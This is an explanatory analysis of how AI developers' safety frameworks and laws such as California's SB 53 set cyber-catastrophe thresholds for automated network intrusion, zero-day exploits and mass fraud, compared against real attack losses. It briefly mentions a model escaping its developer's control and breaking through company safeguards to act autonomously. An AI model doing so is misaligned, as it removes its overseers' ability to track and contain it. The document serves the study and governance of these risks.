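# How AI Safety Frameworks Define Cyber Catastrophe: Network Intrusion, Zero-Day Exploits and Mass Fraud

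## What cyber thresholds are and where they came from

A cyber threshold is a point, set in advance, at which an AI developer must add safeguards to a model or stop. A model reaches it by becoming good enough at breaking into computer systems, or if it would contribute enough to a disaster that begins with a break-in or fraud. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are company policies on the severe risks they test for and how they respond when a model poses one. The frameworks cover "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and nearly all of them address biological or chemical weapons as well as hacking.

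Meta (2025) gave one of the plainer examples in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*. Its list of cyber catastrophes began with the "Automated end-to-end compromise of a best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". The action is a compromise, which in Meta's fuller description extends to holding a company to ransom or stealing its most valuable secrets. The target is a company-sized network with all software updates installed and multi-factor authentication. "Automated" and "end-to-end" mean that the AI does the whole job, from first entry to final goal. The phrase names no actor. Meta wrote that it had considered states and non-state groups, skilled and unskilled, so in principle anyone with access to the model could be the actor.

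A threshold also needs a rule for what the company does when a model reaches it. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model if it "uniquely enabled" such an attack and Meta could find no way to reduce the risk. "Uniquely enabled" meant that the attack would not happen without that particular model. If a model gave an attacker significant help short of that, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta could release anything below that level. In April 2026, Meta replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which describes the same outcome in terms of casualties and financial loss.

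### How an attack unfolds

Security specialists call the sequence of steps in an attack a kill chain. The intruder first gets a foothold, perhaps through an employee's password or a weak spot in a server that faces the internet. A foothold is usually of little use by itself, because an ordinary account gives access to little beyond that employee's files. So the intruder looks for higher privileges, ideally an administrator's, and moves from machine to machine until they reach the data or equipment they came for. They then copy secrets out, lock files until the company pays, or shut something down.

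Defenders may notice an attack at any step, and failing at any one step can end it. "End-to-end" is therefore an important part of Meta's phrase, because a model that is excellent at breaking into a network but can't find its way around inside still needs a capable human beside it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises developers to find the bottlenecks, the steps that defeat most would-be attackers, and to focus their safety effort there.

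Many attacks depend on software flaws, and every framework uses three terms when discussing them. A vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its maker never intended. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the mistake. A patch is the maker's correction, and it protects only those who install it. A "fully patched" network has every available patch installed, which blocks all attacks that rely on a flaw with a published fix. An attacker must then deceive people, find badly configured systems, or use a zero-day vulnerability, which is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

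Finding a vulnerability is the first step towards both exploiting it and patching it. This dual use, which the Forum raises repeatedly, makes cyber thresholds awkward to set, because an ability that looks alarming in a test may also be useful to a company's defenders.

### Four kinds of threshold

The Forum sorts thresholds into four kinds, according to what the developer measures.

Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators like them because the developer knows the number and nobody has to argue about it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) puts California's threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. But more compute does not always mean more risk. The count would not distinguish between two models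 trained with the same number of operations, even if one had been trained far more on programming.

Risk thresholds, at the opposite extreme, limit the likelihood or severity of harm itself. A developer might, for example, accept no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that its model leads to an attack of a given cost. This risk is what people care about, and the other kinds of threshold would hardly be necessary if anyone could estimate it well, but so far nobody can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often work from historical rates of component failure. The estimates that AI developers do produce often rest on expert opinion.

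Most developers have settled on capability thresholds, which describe something the model can do or can help a person do. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for example, includes models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Capabilities are a better indicator of danger than compute counts, and developers can test for them more readily than they can estimate risk. It is still hard to design tests that identify the abilities most closely tied to real harm. The Forum also warned in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a capability threshold used alone can miss how people will use the system after release. The same hacking skill poses different dangers in a model that only a few vetted security firms can use and in one that anybody can download.

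Outcome thresholds start from a harmful event. The developer names the event, describes threat scenarios (ways an attacker could use the model to cause it), and assesses how much the model would contribute. Meta chose this method in 2025 and gave two main reasons. It argued that outcome thresholds should last longer, because capabilities change quickly while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same. It also argued that a developer that looks at outcomes is less likely to treat a model as dangerous merely because it has an ability that defenders also want. However, it is difficult to make the scenarios both realistic and complete. Meta also conceded in a footnote that evaluation science could not yet provide definitive numbers for how much a model helps an attacker, and left that judgment to experts and senior managers.

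The Forum's table of its members' cyber thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, lists five companies under "capability" and only Meta under "outcome". These labels are imprecise. Google DeepMind's threshold is in the capability group but includes the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", which concerns outcomes and even risk. Meta's phrase about the corporate network, read alone, describes a capability and mentions no harm. Meta's 2026 rewording, which mentions casualties and financial loss, fits the outcome label much better.

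Developers can also combine different kinds of threshold. The Forum suggests using compute as a first signal that a model deserves attention, then comparing the model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. With every kind of threshold, certain duties follow if a model reaches it. In its 2025 report on risk taxonomy, the Forum argued that this conditional approach suits dangers that have not yet arrived, because the developer avoids building expensive safeguards years too soon or starting on them too late.

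### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models and is now called METR. The group set out its own version on 26 September in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It argued that a developer should state in advance which observations about dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to keep building larger models, what protections it would need, and which tests would give early warning. METR wanted companies to adopt such policies voluntarily because they could do so quickly, and it hoped regulators would later build on what worked. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

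Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the UK and South Korean governments jointly announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), signed by sixteen companies. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. Companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the state of their safeguards or the setting in which they released the model, provided that it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. Meta's 2025 framework, which took effect on 3 February, was a response to this promise.

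By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds in METR's broad sense, which also covers Meta's outcomes. Eleven mentioned cyber misuse in some form; METR's entry for Naver, a South Korean internet company, mentions only loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example. Not every signatory had fully kept the Seoul promise. METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published no framework, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

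Companies can also publish a framework without making precise commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had since published fuller versions, but criticized these for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and clear authority over decisions.

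Developers publish these frameworks partly because the law now requires them to. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at such a law, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 followed their report, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the statute defines using figures for deaths, injuries and property damage.

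The California law lets each developer set its own thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower on cyber than most company policies. The relevant clause covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it excludes attacks by a human hacker who only gets advice from a model.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers that sign it to treat large-scale cyber offence as one of several specified systemic risks. For each risk, they define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches its highest cyber tier must therefore add a new one. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

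### The claim of an emerging consensus

The Forum concludes from its members' frameworks that the industry is converging on two cyber thresholds. The first is a model that significantly enables people with limited security training to carry out sophisticated attacks. The second is an AI system that carries out an entire attack without human intervention. Helping non-experts is a concern because the necessary skill has so far been scarce, and a model that supplies it increases the number of people who can do serious damage. Autonomous attacks are a concern because human attackers can work on only so many targets at once, whereas an AI system could attack many without rest, perhaps faster than defenders could respond.

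The claim only loosely fits the thresholds that the Forum quotes beside it. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, who is more skilled than a novice. Google DeepMind's mentions neither novices nor automation, and OpenAI's doesn't mention an attacker. Anthropic's entry is odder, because the policy METR examined in December 2025 listed cyber operations as a matter for further investigation, with the exact threshold "not clear at present". Anthropic has revised that policy several times since. The Forum admits that its members have no common measure of "significant" help or of the "best practice" security that a target should have. It also observes that frameworks generally don't address the most skilled and best-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm.

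Still, the two worries also appear outside the Forum's membership. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote about automating powerful offensive operations. Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, described a malicious attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Nearly every Forum member also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities as a major marker, and several specify that the target must be well defended. Developers seem to agree on which threats to worry about, but much less on where to set the thresholds.

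Mass fraud is not one of the two thresholds, and Meta is the only one of the Forum's six members to list it. Meta describes the outcome as widespread economic damage from long-form fraud, meaning scams in which the swindler keeps up a relationship or conversation for days or months, such as a false romance that leads to a false investment. Microsoft places help with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, at its "medium" level, two steps below the top. The Forum's table includes Meta's fraud outcome, although a note under the table says that it shows only thresholds on which there is consensus.

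## Deciding how much damage counts as a catastrophe

Before a developer can say which hacking abilities are too dangerous, it has to decide how bad an attack must be to count as a catastrophe. Current thresholds vary widely. In California, a billion dollars of damage is enough, while OpenAI sets its threshold at hundreds of billions. The least severe of Anthropic's examples is the destabilization of global systems, and Meta and Google DeepMind use only adjectives to describe how severe the damage must be.

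### What the laws count

California's SB 53 contains the most detailed test. The quotations here are from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text in an archive of AI laws. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than a billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from "a single incident", and the model must have behaved in one of a few listed ways.

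The list includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The remaining entry covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without supervision, along with anything else it does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", or obtaining property by lying, so an AI system that ran a billion-dollar swindle on its own would qualify. The law is stricter about weapons than about hacking, because giving expert advice on a weapon is enough by itself to meet the definition.

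The money test covers damage to intangible property, which presumably includes data and trade secrets, but not a fall in share prices. Without that exclusion, a modest breach could legally count as a catastrophe because share prices fell sharply afterward. The law also excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. It does not define "incident", though one piece of malware that spreads through thousands of companies is presumably a single incident. If a model breaks into a thousand companies one at a time and costs each of them $2 million, each break-in may be a separate incident that is too small to count, even though the losses total $2 billion. Fraud raises the same problem because its losses are spread across many separate victims.

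The casualty threshold changed while legislators were drafting the bill. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version lists more than 100 people, and a billion dollars in damage to "rights in money or property". In a later Assembly analysis, the casualty figure is 50 and the description of damage no longer mentions money. The law's opening findings explain neither the 50 nor the billion. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, such as what counts as a frontier model, but not to the damage figures. Unless legislators raise the billion-dollar threshold, inflation will slowly lower it in real terms.

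Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists New York's original test as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definition almost word for word, including the exclusion for share prices. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the two definitions as the same.

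The EU's Code of Practice sets no numerical threshold for cyber harm. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes the danger as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", and gives infrastructure as the example. This includes making attacks easier for newcomers or more damaging, so the Code covers a human hacker using an AI assistant, while California's cyber clause does not. A risk is "systemic" only if it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The case is stronger, though none of these features is required, if the harm arrives faster than countermeasures, sets off chain reactions, or is hard to reverse, or if a few people can do disproportionate damage. A large cyberattack could have all of these features.

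### What the developers count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a far higher threshold than the American laws. It defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars". The minimums are therefore about 2,000 people and $200 billion, which are 40 times and 200 times California's figures. The money figures are only roughly comparable, because economic damage includes lost production and trade as well as damaged property. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its wider safety work covers lesser harms.

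OpenAI has a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law. This definition covers risks that include more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. OpenAI acknowledges there that the document may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, but the cyber thresholds in the two documents barely differ. The highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the "Critical" level of the Preparedness Framework almost verbatim, and the tier below it repeats most of the "High" level. OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same description of a dangerous model whether the harm is $1 billion or at least $200 billion. This suggests that the severity figure had little influence on where OpenAI put its capability thresholds, although one defence is that a model able to cause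 the smaller disaster might well be able to cause the larger one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in "its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". Its examples are "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which probably involve far more damage than even OpenAI's threshold requires. The policy names SB 53 but leaves the law's figures to separate compliance documents.

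In proposals for governments published in June, however, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with the one in California's SB 53. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want the law to cover billion-dollar disasters while it keeps its own policy focused on worse ones. But "catastrophic risk" has a much broader meaning in Anthropic's advice to lawmakers than in its own policy.

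Google DeepMind's phrase is "expected harm at severe scale". METR quotes it from version 3.0 of the company's framework, in the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the cyber threshold uses it too. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 2%. It has added $1 billion a year of expected harm, even though in most years nothing happens:

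(0.02 − 0.01) × $100 billion = $1 billion

This treats probability more carefully than California's "foreseeable and material risk" does, because a small increase in a very large danger still counts. But the passages that METR quotes give no figure for "severe", so an outsider cannot do the calculation.

Meta's 2026 framework names three cyber outcomes, all of which involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Meta puts no number on either, but the wording sets a lower bar for financial loss, which need only be "significant", than for casualties, which must be "large-scale". One of Meta's examples is an attacker who holds a company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets, which could cost much less than a billion dollars. Taken literally, Meta's financial threshold may be the lowest of all, although the framework also requires a catastrophic outcome to be "devastating".

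### Meta's four criteria

That requirement is one of four that an outcome must meet before Meta will include it. The four requirements largely take the place of a numerical threshold for damage.

- **Plausible.** Meta must be able to trace a causal path to the disaster and describe at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate. This rules out a general fear that AI will "break the internet" if nobody can explain how. It also rules out real dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and Meta admits in a footnote that there may be some.
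- **Catastrophic.** The effects must be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Everyday cybercrime, such as a batch of stolen card numbers, drops out here. This is the criterion that actually concerns severity, and it is the vaguest.
- **Net new.** The outcome must be impossible today "as described" without general-purpose AI. The description can include the scale of the attack, the kind of attacker and the cost. A model that lets expert hackers do what they already do, for the same money, adds nothing new. But if an amateur could use it to carry out an attack that now takes a government agency, the outcome would be new even though the damage was familiar.
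- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to repair it. This rules out damage that builds slowly enough for defenders to put it right. Only one half has to be true. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital meets the criterion through speed, even if the hospital later restores its files. The theft of a secret design can meet it through permanence, even if the losses take years to appear.

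Meta says that harms which fail a criterion are still serious and that other safety processes deal with them. OpenAI uses a very similar list, which it credits partly to Meta, and adds that the harm must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm. Risks that don't meet the criteria can still go into a separate group for further research.

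The requirement that damage be fast or permanent is probably the most contestable of these conditions. A five-year campaign of small intrusions that cost $300 billion in total would be a disaster by any ordinary standard. Yet it would not meet California's single-incident rule, and it could also fail Meta's criterion if defenders could repair the damage from each intrusion. The EU's approach seems better on this point because it treats speed and irreversibility as making a risk more serious but does not require them.

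### Four attacks measured against the tests

These figures can be compared with the losses from some of the costliest attacks on record. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the data-destroying malware NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. A month before NotPetya, WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated that losses from WannaCry could reach $4 billion, while other estimates were in the hundreds of millions.

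The more recent cases each began with an attack on one company. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, said the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. In 2025, an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events by their cost, estimated the loss to the UK economy at £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion).

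| Attack | Estimated loss | More than $1 billion in property (California and New York) | At least $200 billion in economic damage (OpenAI's "severe harm") |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Probably | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | Depends on the estimate | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | Only if enough of the response costs and lost business count as property | No |
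| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Only if enough of the lost production counts as property | No |

The table compares only the size of the loss. None of these attacks is known to have killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, and none would meet the full legal definition, because no frontier model carried them out.

Much of the damage from the Jaguar Land Rover attack was lost production at the company and its suppliers. If a court decided that lost income is not "property", one of the most expensive cyberattacks in British history might not meet California's threshold. OpenAI's term, "economic damage", avoids that problem, but reaching $200 billion would take twenty attacks as damaging as NotPetya.

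Both positions have drawbacks. With a threshold of around $1 billion, human attackers already cause catastrophes every few years without help from a frontier model, so a developer has to work out whether its model would make them more frequent, cheaper or possible for people who couldn't cause them before. With a threshold of $200 billion, all of these attacks fall far short, and a developer has no comparable event from which to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

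### Whether to use a number

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that outsiders can check whether a company has kept its commitment. If a company commits to preventing billion-dollar attacks and one happens, they can point to the failure. A company that commits to preventing "significant" losses can decide afterwards what it meant. This supports the Future of Life Institute's complaint that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. "Severe", "catastrophic" and "large-scale" sound like near-synonyms, and without the figures a reader couldn't tell that OpenAI's two definitions differ by a factor of 200.

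Cyber losses are hard to measure and take a long time to add up. In April 2024, UnitedHealth expected the Change Healthcare attack to cost it up to $1.6 billion that year. By January 2025, the figure had nearly doubled. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident, which includes harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days of discovering it. A developer could easily reach that deadline without knowing whether the damage had passed a billion dollars.

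A deeper objection is that developers must apply a damage threshold before any damage has occurred. To decide whether to release a model, a developer must forecast the size of a possible attack and how much the model would contribute to it. Nobody can audit that forecast the way they can audit a company's accounts. Even with a clear threshold of $1 billion, two honest teams could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

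These are good reasons not to treat the figures as precise, but weaker reasons for having no figure at all. Although estimates of WannaCry's damage differ by perhaps a factor of ten, the gap between California's threshold and OpenAI's is much larger. The public would learn far more about Meta's or Google DeepMind's intentions from even a rough figure, such as "tens of billions of dollars", than from an adjective. The developer would still need a separate description of the abilities to test for.

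### Can cyber harm reach the scale of biological harm?

Developers generally treat both cyberattacks and biological threats as potentially catastrophic, but the largest death tolls they cite are for biological threats. OpenAI writes that a novel biological threat "could cause millions of deaths" and that society would have few safeguards against it. It warns that the most dangerous cyber abilities could lead to "catastrophe" through attacks on military or industrial systems, but gives no death toll. Anthropic's standard for novel chemical and biological weapons is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts.

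There are good reasons for the difference. A pathogen kills directly and spreads from person to person, while a cyberattack usually kills by interrupting services such as hospital care or electricity. That gives people a chance to prevent deaths by switching to manual controls or bringing in generators. Defenders can also restore data from backups and send a patch to millions of machines within days, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Past attacks also support the distinction, since even NotPetya caused mostly financial damage.

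One argument for treating cyberattacks as potential catastrophes is that much of modern life depends on the same software. A flaw in one widely used program can expose hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and the backups that would normally contain the damage may fail too. The European Commission's chapter lists such cascades among the features of systemic risk. Anthropic groups offensive cyber operations with biological weapons and two other risks whose harm it considers severe and difficult to reverse. OpenAI tracks only risks with a plausible route to severe harm, so its decision to track cybersecurity implies that it thinks a cyberattack could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

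Past attacks are also a poor guide to the upper limit on damage, because they depended on scarce human skill, and that constraint is weakening. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Current evidence suggests that cyberattacks could more plausibly match a pandemic's economic damage than its death toll. Attacks that make another kind of disaster more likely are the hardest to classify. OpenAI gives the example of a model that could act on its own for long periods and break through the company's technical safeguards. The company might then be unable to track or contain any of the other risks, including the biological ones.

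## Defining automated intrusion into a protected network

Testers can't work out from a damage figure what a model has to be able to do. Meta and OpenAI have both tried to describe this for network break-ins, and Meta has done so twice.

### Meta's two versions of Cyber 1

Meta calls its intrusion outcome "Cyber 1". In 2025, the label meant the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected according to best practice. Since April 2026, it has meant a model that "substantially lowers the barrier or reduces cost" of a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta gives most of the detail in the threat scenario it describes under each outcome.

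| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A fully patched company network with "state of the art security best practices" | Any environment with security "typical for that class of environment" | Easier to reach |
| Automation | "Complete end to end automation" | The AI "substantially contributes" | Easier to reach |
| Cost and time | Well below black-market prices, or in a short time | Well below what is feasible without frontier AI | Depends on the attack |
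| Harm | None stated beyond a goal such as ransom or theft | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | Harder to reach |

The new target covers many organisations that the old one excluded. Suppose most hospitals run some outdated software. In 2025, a model that could shut such a hospital down would not have reached Cyber 1, because the hospital did not follow best practice. Now it could, because the hospital's security is typical of hospitals. The target also no longer has to be a company, so a water utility would count. The change matters less for organisations such as large banks, whose typical security may already be close to best practice. Typical security is also easier to check, because a survey can establish how many companies of a given size use multi-factor authentication, whereas best practice is a matter of professional opinion.

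Dropping the requirement for complete automation probably has a larger effect. A model that needed a human expert halfway through could not meet the 2025 scenario. Under the 2026 text, a model that only helps a human crew is enough if its help is a "material factor" in the result, which is Meta's definition of a substantial contribution. Meta's examples of the relevant abilities changed in the same direction. The only example in 2025 was solving complex hacking puzzles as well as a professional. The 2026 list includes running whole intrusions, writing personalised phishing messages at massive scale, creating malware that evades common detection tools, and mapping complex networks much faster than a professional. A human crew could use the phishing messages, malware or network map and do the rest of the intrusion itself.

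Meta's new cost test can be harder or easier to meet than the old one, depending on the attack. In 2025, Meta compared the cost of using a model with black-market prices, but it now uses the cost of what is feasible without frontier AI. Suppose criminals charge $100,000 for a break-in that costs them $40,000 to carry out without frontier AI. A model that does the job for $35,000 is far cheaper than the black market but only slightly cheaper than the criminals' own cost, so the new test is harder to meet. The new test becomes the easier one once criminals adopt AI and cut their prices. If they sold the same break-in for $12,000, a model that did it for $10,000 would save only $2,000 compared with the black market, but $30,000 compared with doing the job without frontier AI.

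In both versions, an attack can qualify by being fast even if it isn't cheap. The 2025 scenario required an attack in a "short amount of time", while the 2026 one requires significantly less time than people would need without frontier AI. A three-week attack could therefore count under the 2026 version if it would otherwise take six months.

The harm requirement is the only change that clearly makes Cyber 1 harder to reach, and it is smaller than it looks because Meta already considered harm in 2025. That year's scenario ended with the compromise, which Meta treated as one essential part of the route to a catastrophe. If a model appeared to uniquely enable the compromise, Meta would pause development and investigate whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe. The 2026 scenario includes the casualties or losses, so a model that would not enable them stays below the threshold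 without a follow-up investigation into harm.

Each version covers some cases better than the other. A model that helps experienced criminals paralyse a chain of hospitals with ordinary security could reach the 2026 threshold but not the 2025 one. A model that steals a $2 million design from a small, very well protected engineering firm, with no human help, fits the 2025 text better. The 2026 version seems the better guide to catastrophe, because attackers have no reason to prefer well-protected victims. According to Meta's change log, "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for how much a model must matter. The rewording of Cyber 1 isn't listed there, so readers can only infer the reasons for it.

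### OpenAI's two levels and the word "or"

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do that by automating either end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful in real operations. A model reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when its user supplies only a high-level goal, or if it can develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention.

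OpenAI is worried about a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack at the High level, and about new kinds of attack at the Critical level. It considers the new kinds the most serious because they are unpredictable and rare.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level "if either of the following conditions is met". It is therefore easier to show that a model is Critical, which takes one convincing demonstration of either condition, than to show that it isn't, which requires ruling out both. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026, and the evidence it described concerned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI did not report that Astra had taken over a company's network, which the definition does not require.

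To meet the intrusion half of the definition, a model must devise an attack and carry it out from beginning to end, using a novel strategy against a hardened target, given only the goal. A model that did all this with a familiar strategy would not meet the definition, however much damage it could do, and would probably be rated High instead.

OpenAI's High threshold has a looser structure because "including by" introduces the two alternatives as examples of removing a bottleneck, and there could be others. A model that wrote convincing phishing messages for every employee of ten thousand companies might reach High even if it couldn't break into anything itself. Meta's framework also has alternatives, because a substantial contribution to any one threat scenario is enough.

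OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025 and was still applying them in September 2026, although Constantin (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, adds examples to its versions of the two levels, Tier 2 and Tier 3. OpenAI (2026) wrote when publishing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so the examples help to interpret the older definitions but don't replace them.

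### How much the model must do alone

The start and end points of an end-to-end attack aren't obvious. If testers give the model an employee's password, it skips a step that stops many attackers. If the model gains an administrator's privileges and goes no further, it controls the network but hasn't collected a ransom or stolen any designs. Meta's scenario and its description of realistic tests suggest that the model has to gain its own initial access and that the attack ends when it achieves a goal such as locking the company's files or copying its secrets. Collecting and laundering the ransom would come later, and Meta lists automated money movement under its separate fraud outcome.

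The steps in between are hard to join up. If an attack has five steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all five in one attempt is only about 33%, assuming the steps are independent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

In *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found that Meta's model handled many individual techniques but did not consistently combine them into longer operations. Such a model would fall short of Meta's 2025 wording and of OpenAI's descriptions of end-to-end attacks, but it could still meet Meta's 2026 wording if people connected the techniques for it. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta concluded that it could not rule out that the updated model, before safeguards, had reached the high threshold in cybersecurity.

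OpenAI's Critical level uses the phrase "without human intervention" only in the half about zero-day exploits. For intrusions, the condition is instead that the model receives only a high-level goal. A person who approves a step intervenes, but doesn't necessarily tell the model anything about how to proceed, so the model could still be working from the goal alone. OpenAI may also read "without human intervention" loosely. It summarised its finding on Astra by saying that the model could find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", which allows for a person guiding some of them.

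OpenAI's High threshold only requires the model to automate the operation. OpenAI has a separate research category for models that can carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", and it would have less need of that category if High already required complete independence. The Frontier Model Forum is inconsistent about how much human involvement its definition allows. Its report describes the industry's shared threshold as attacks "without human intervention", but later as "fully, or mostly, automated" attacks with minimal intervention.

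How much skilled work a human contributes matters more than how often they step in. If a model needed five minutes of a person's time for each intrusion, one person could supervise 96 intrusions in an eight-hour shift. If each intrusion needed four hours of expert help, the same person could manage two. Both cases involve human intervention, but it limits the number of attacks much more in the second.

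Meta already has wording close to this distinction. One of its provisional outcomes concerns drones and other machines that a human initially directs "but with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is nearly the same phrase as in California's law. The word "meaningful" would let Meta disregard a click made only as a formality. But a person who seriously considers whether to go ahead provides meaningful oversight even if they take only ten seconds, so the phrase would not settle every case.

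### What counts as a well-protected network

Administrators harden a network through ordinary security work, such as installing updates, removing unneeded programs, closing default accounts, requiring a second proof of identity at login and setting up monitoring. No single step makes a network hardened, and OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" adds a second level that also lacks a clear boundary. The company's table of thresholds doesn't list the controls that a target at either level should have. In the Astra tests, OpenAI used "hardened" for a browser and an operating system. There the word refers to the software's own defences, which show little about how well a company has set up its network.

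Meta's 2025 text came closer to a definition because it gave full patching and multi-factor authentication as examples. But a company can have both and still give every employee access to every file, and "state of the art" suggests much more. The 2026 framework describes the target in three ways: "typical" security in the scenario, "hardened enterprise scale environments" in the first example of a relevant ability, and "standard defenses" in the realistic tests. A hardened network should be harder to break into than a typical one, so a model could fulfil the scenario without having the example ability.

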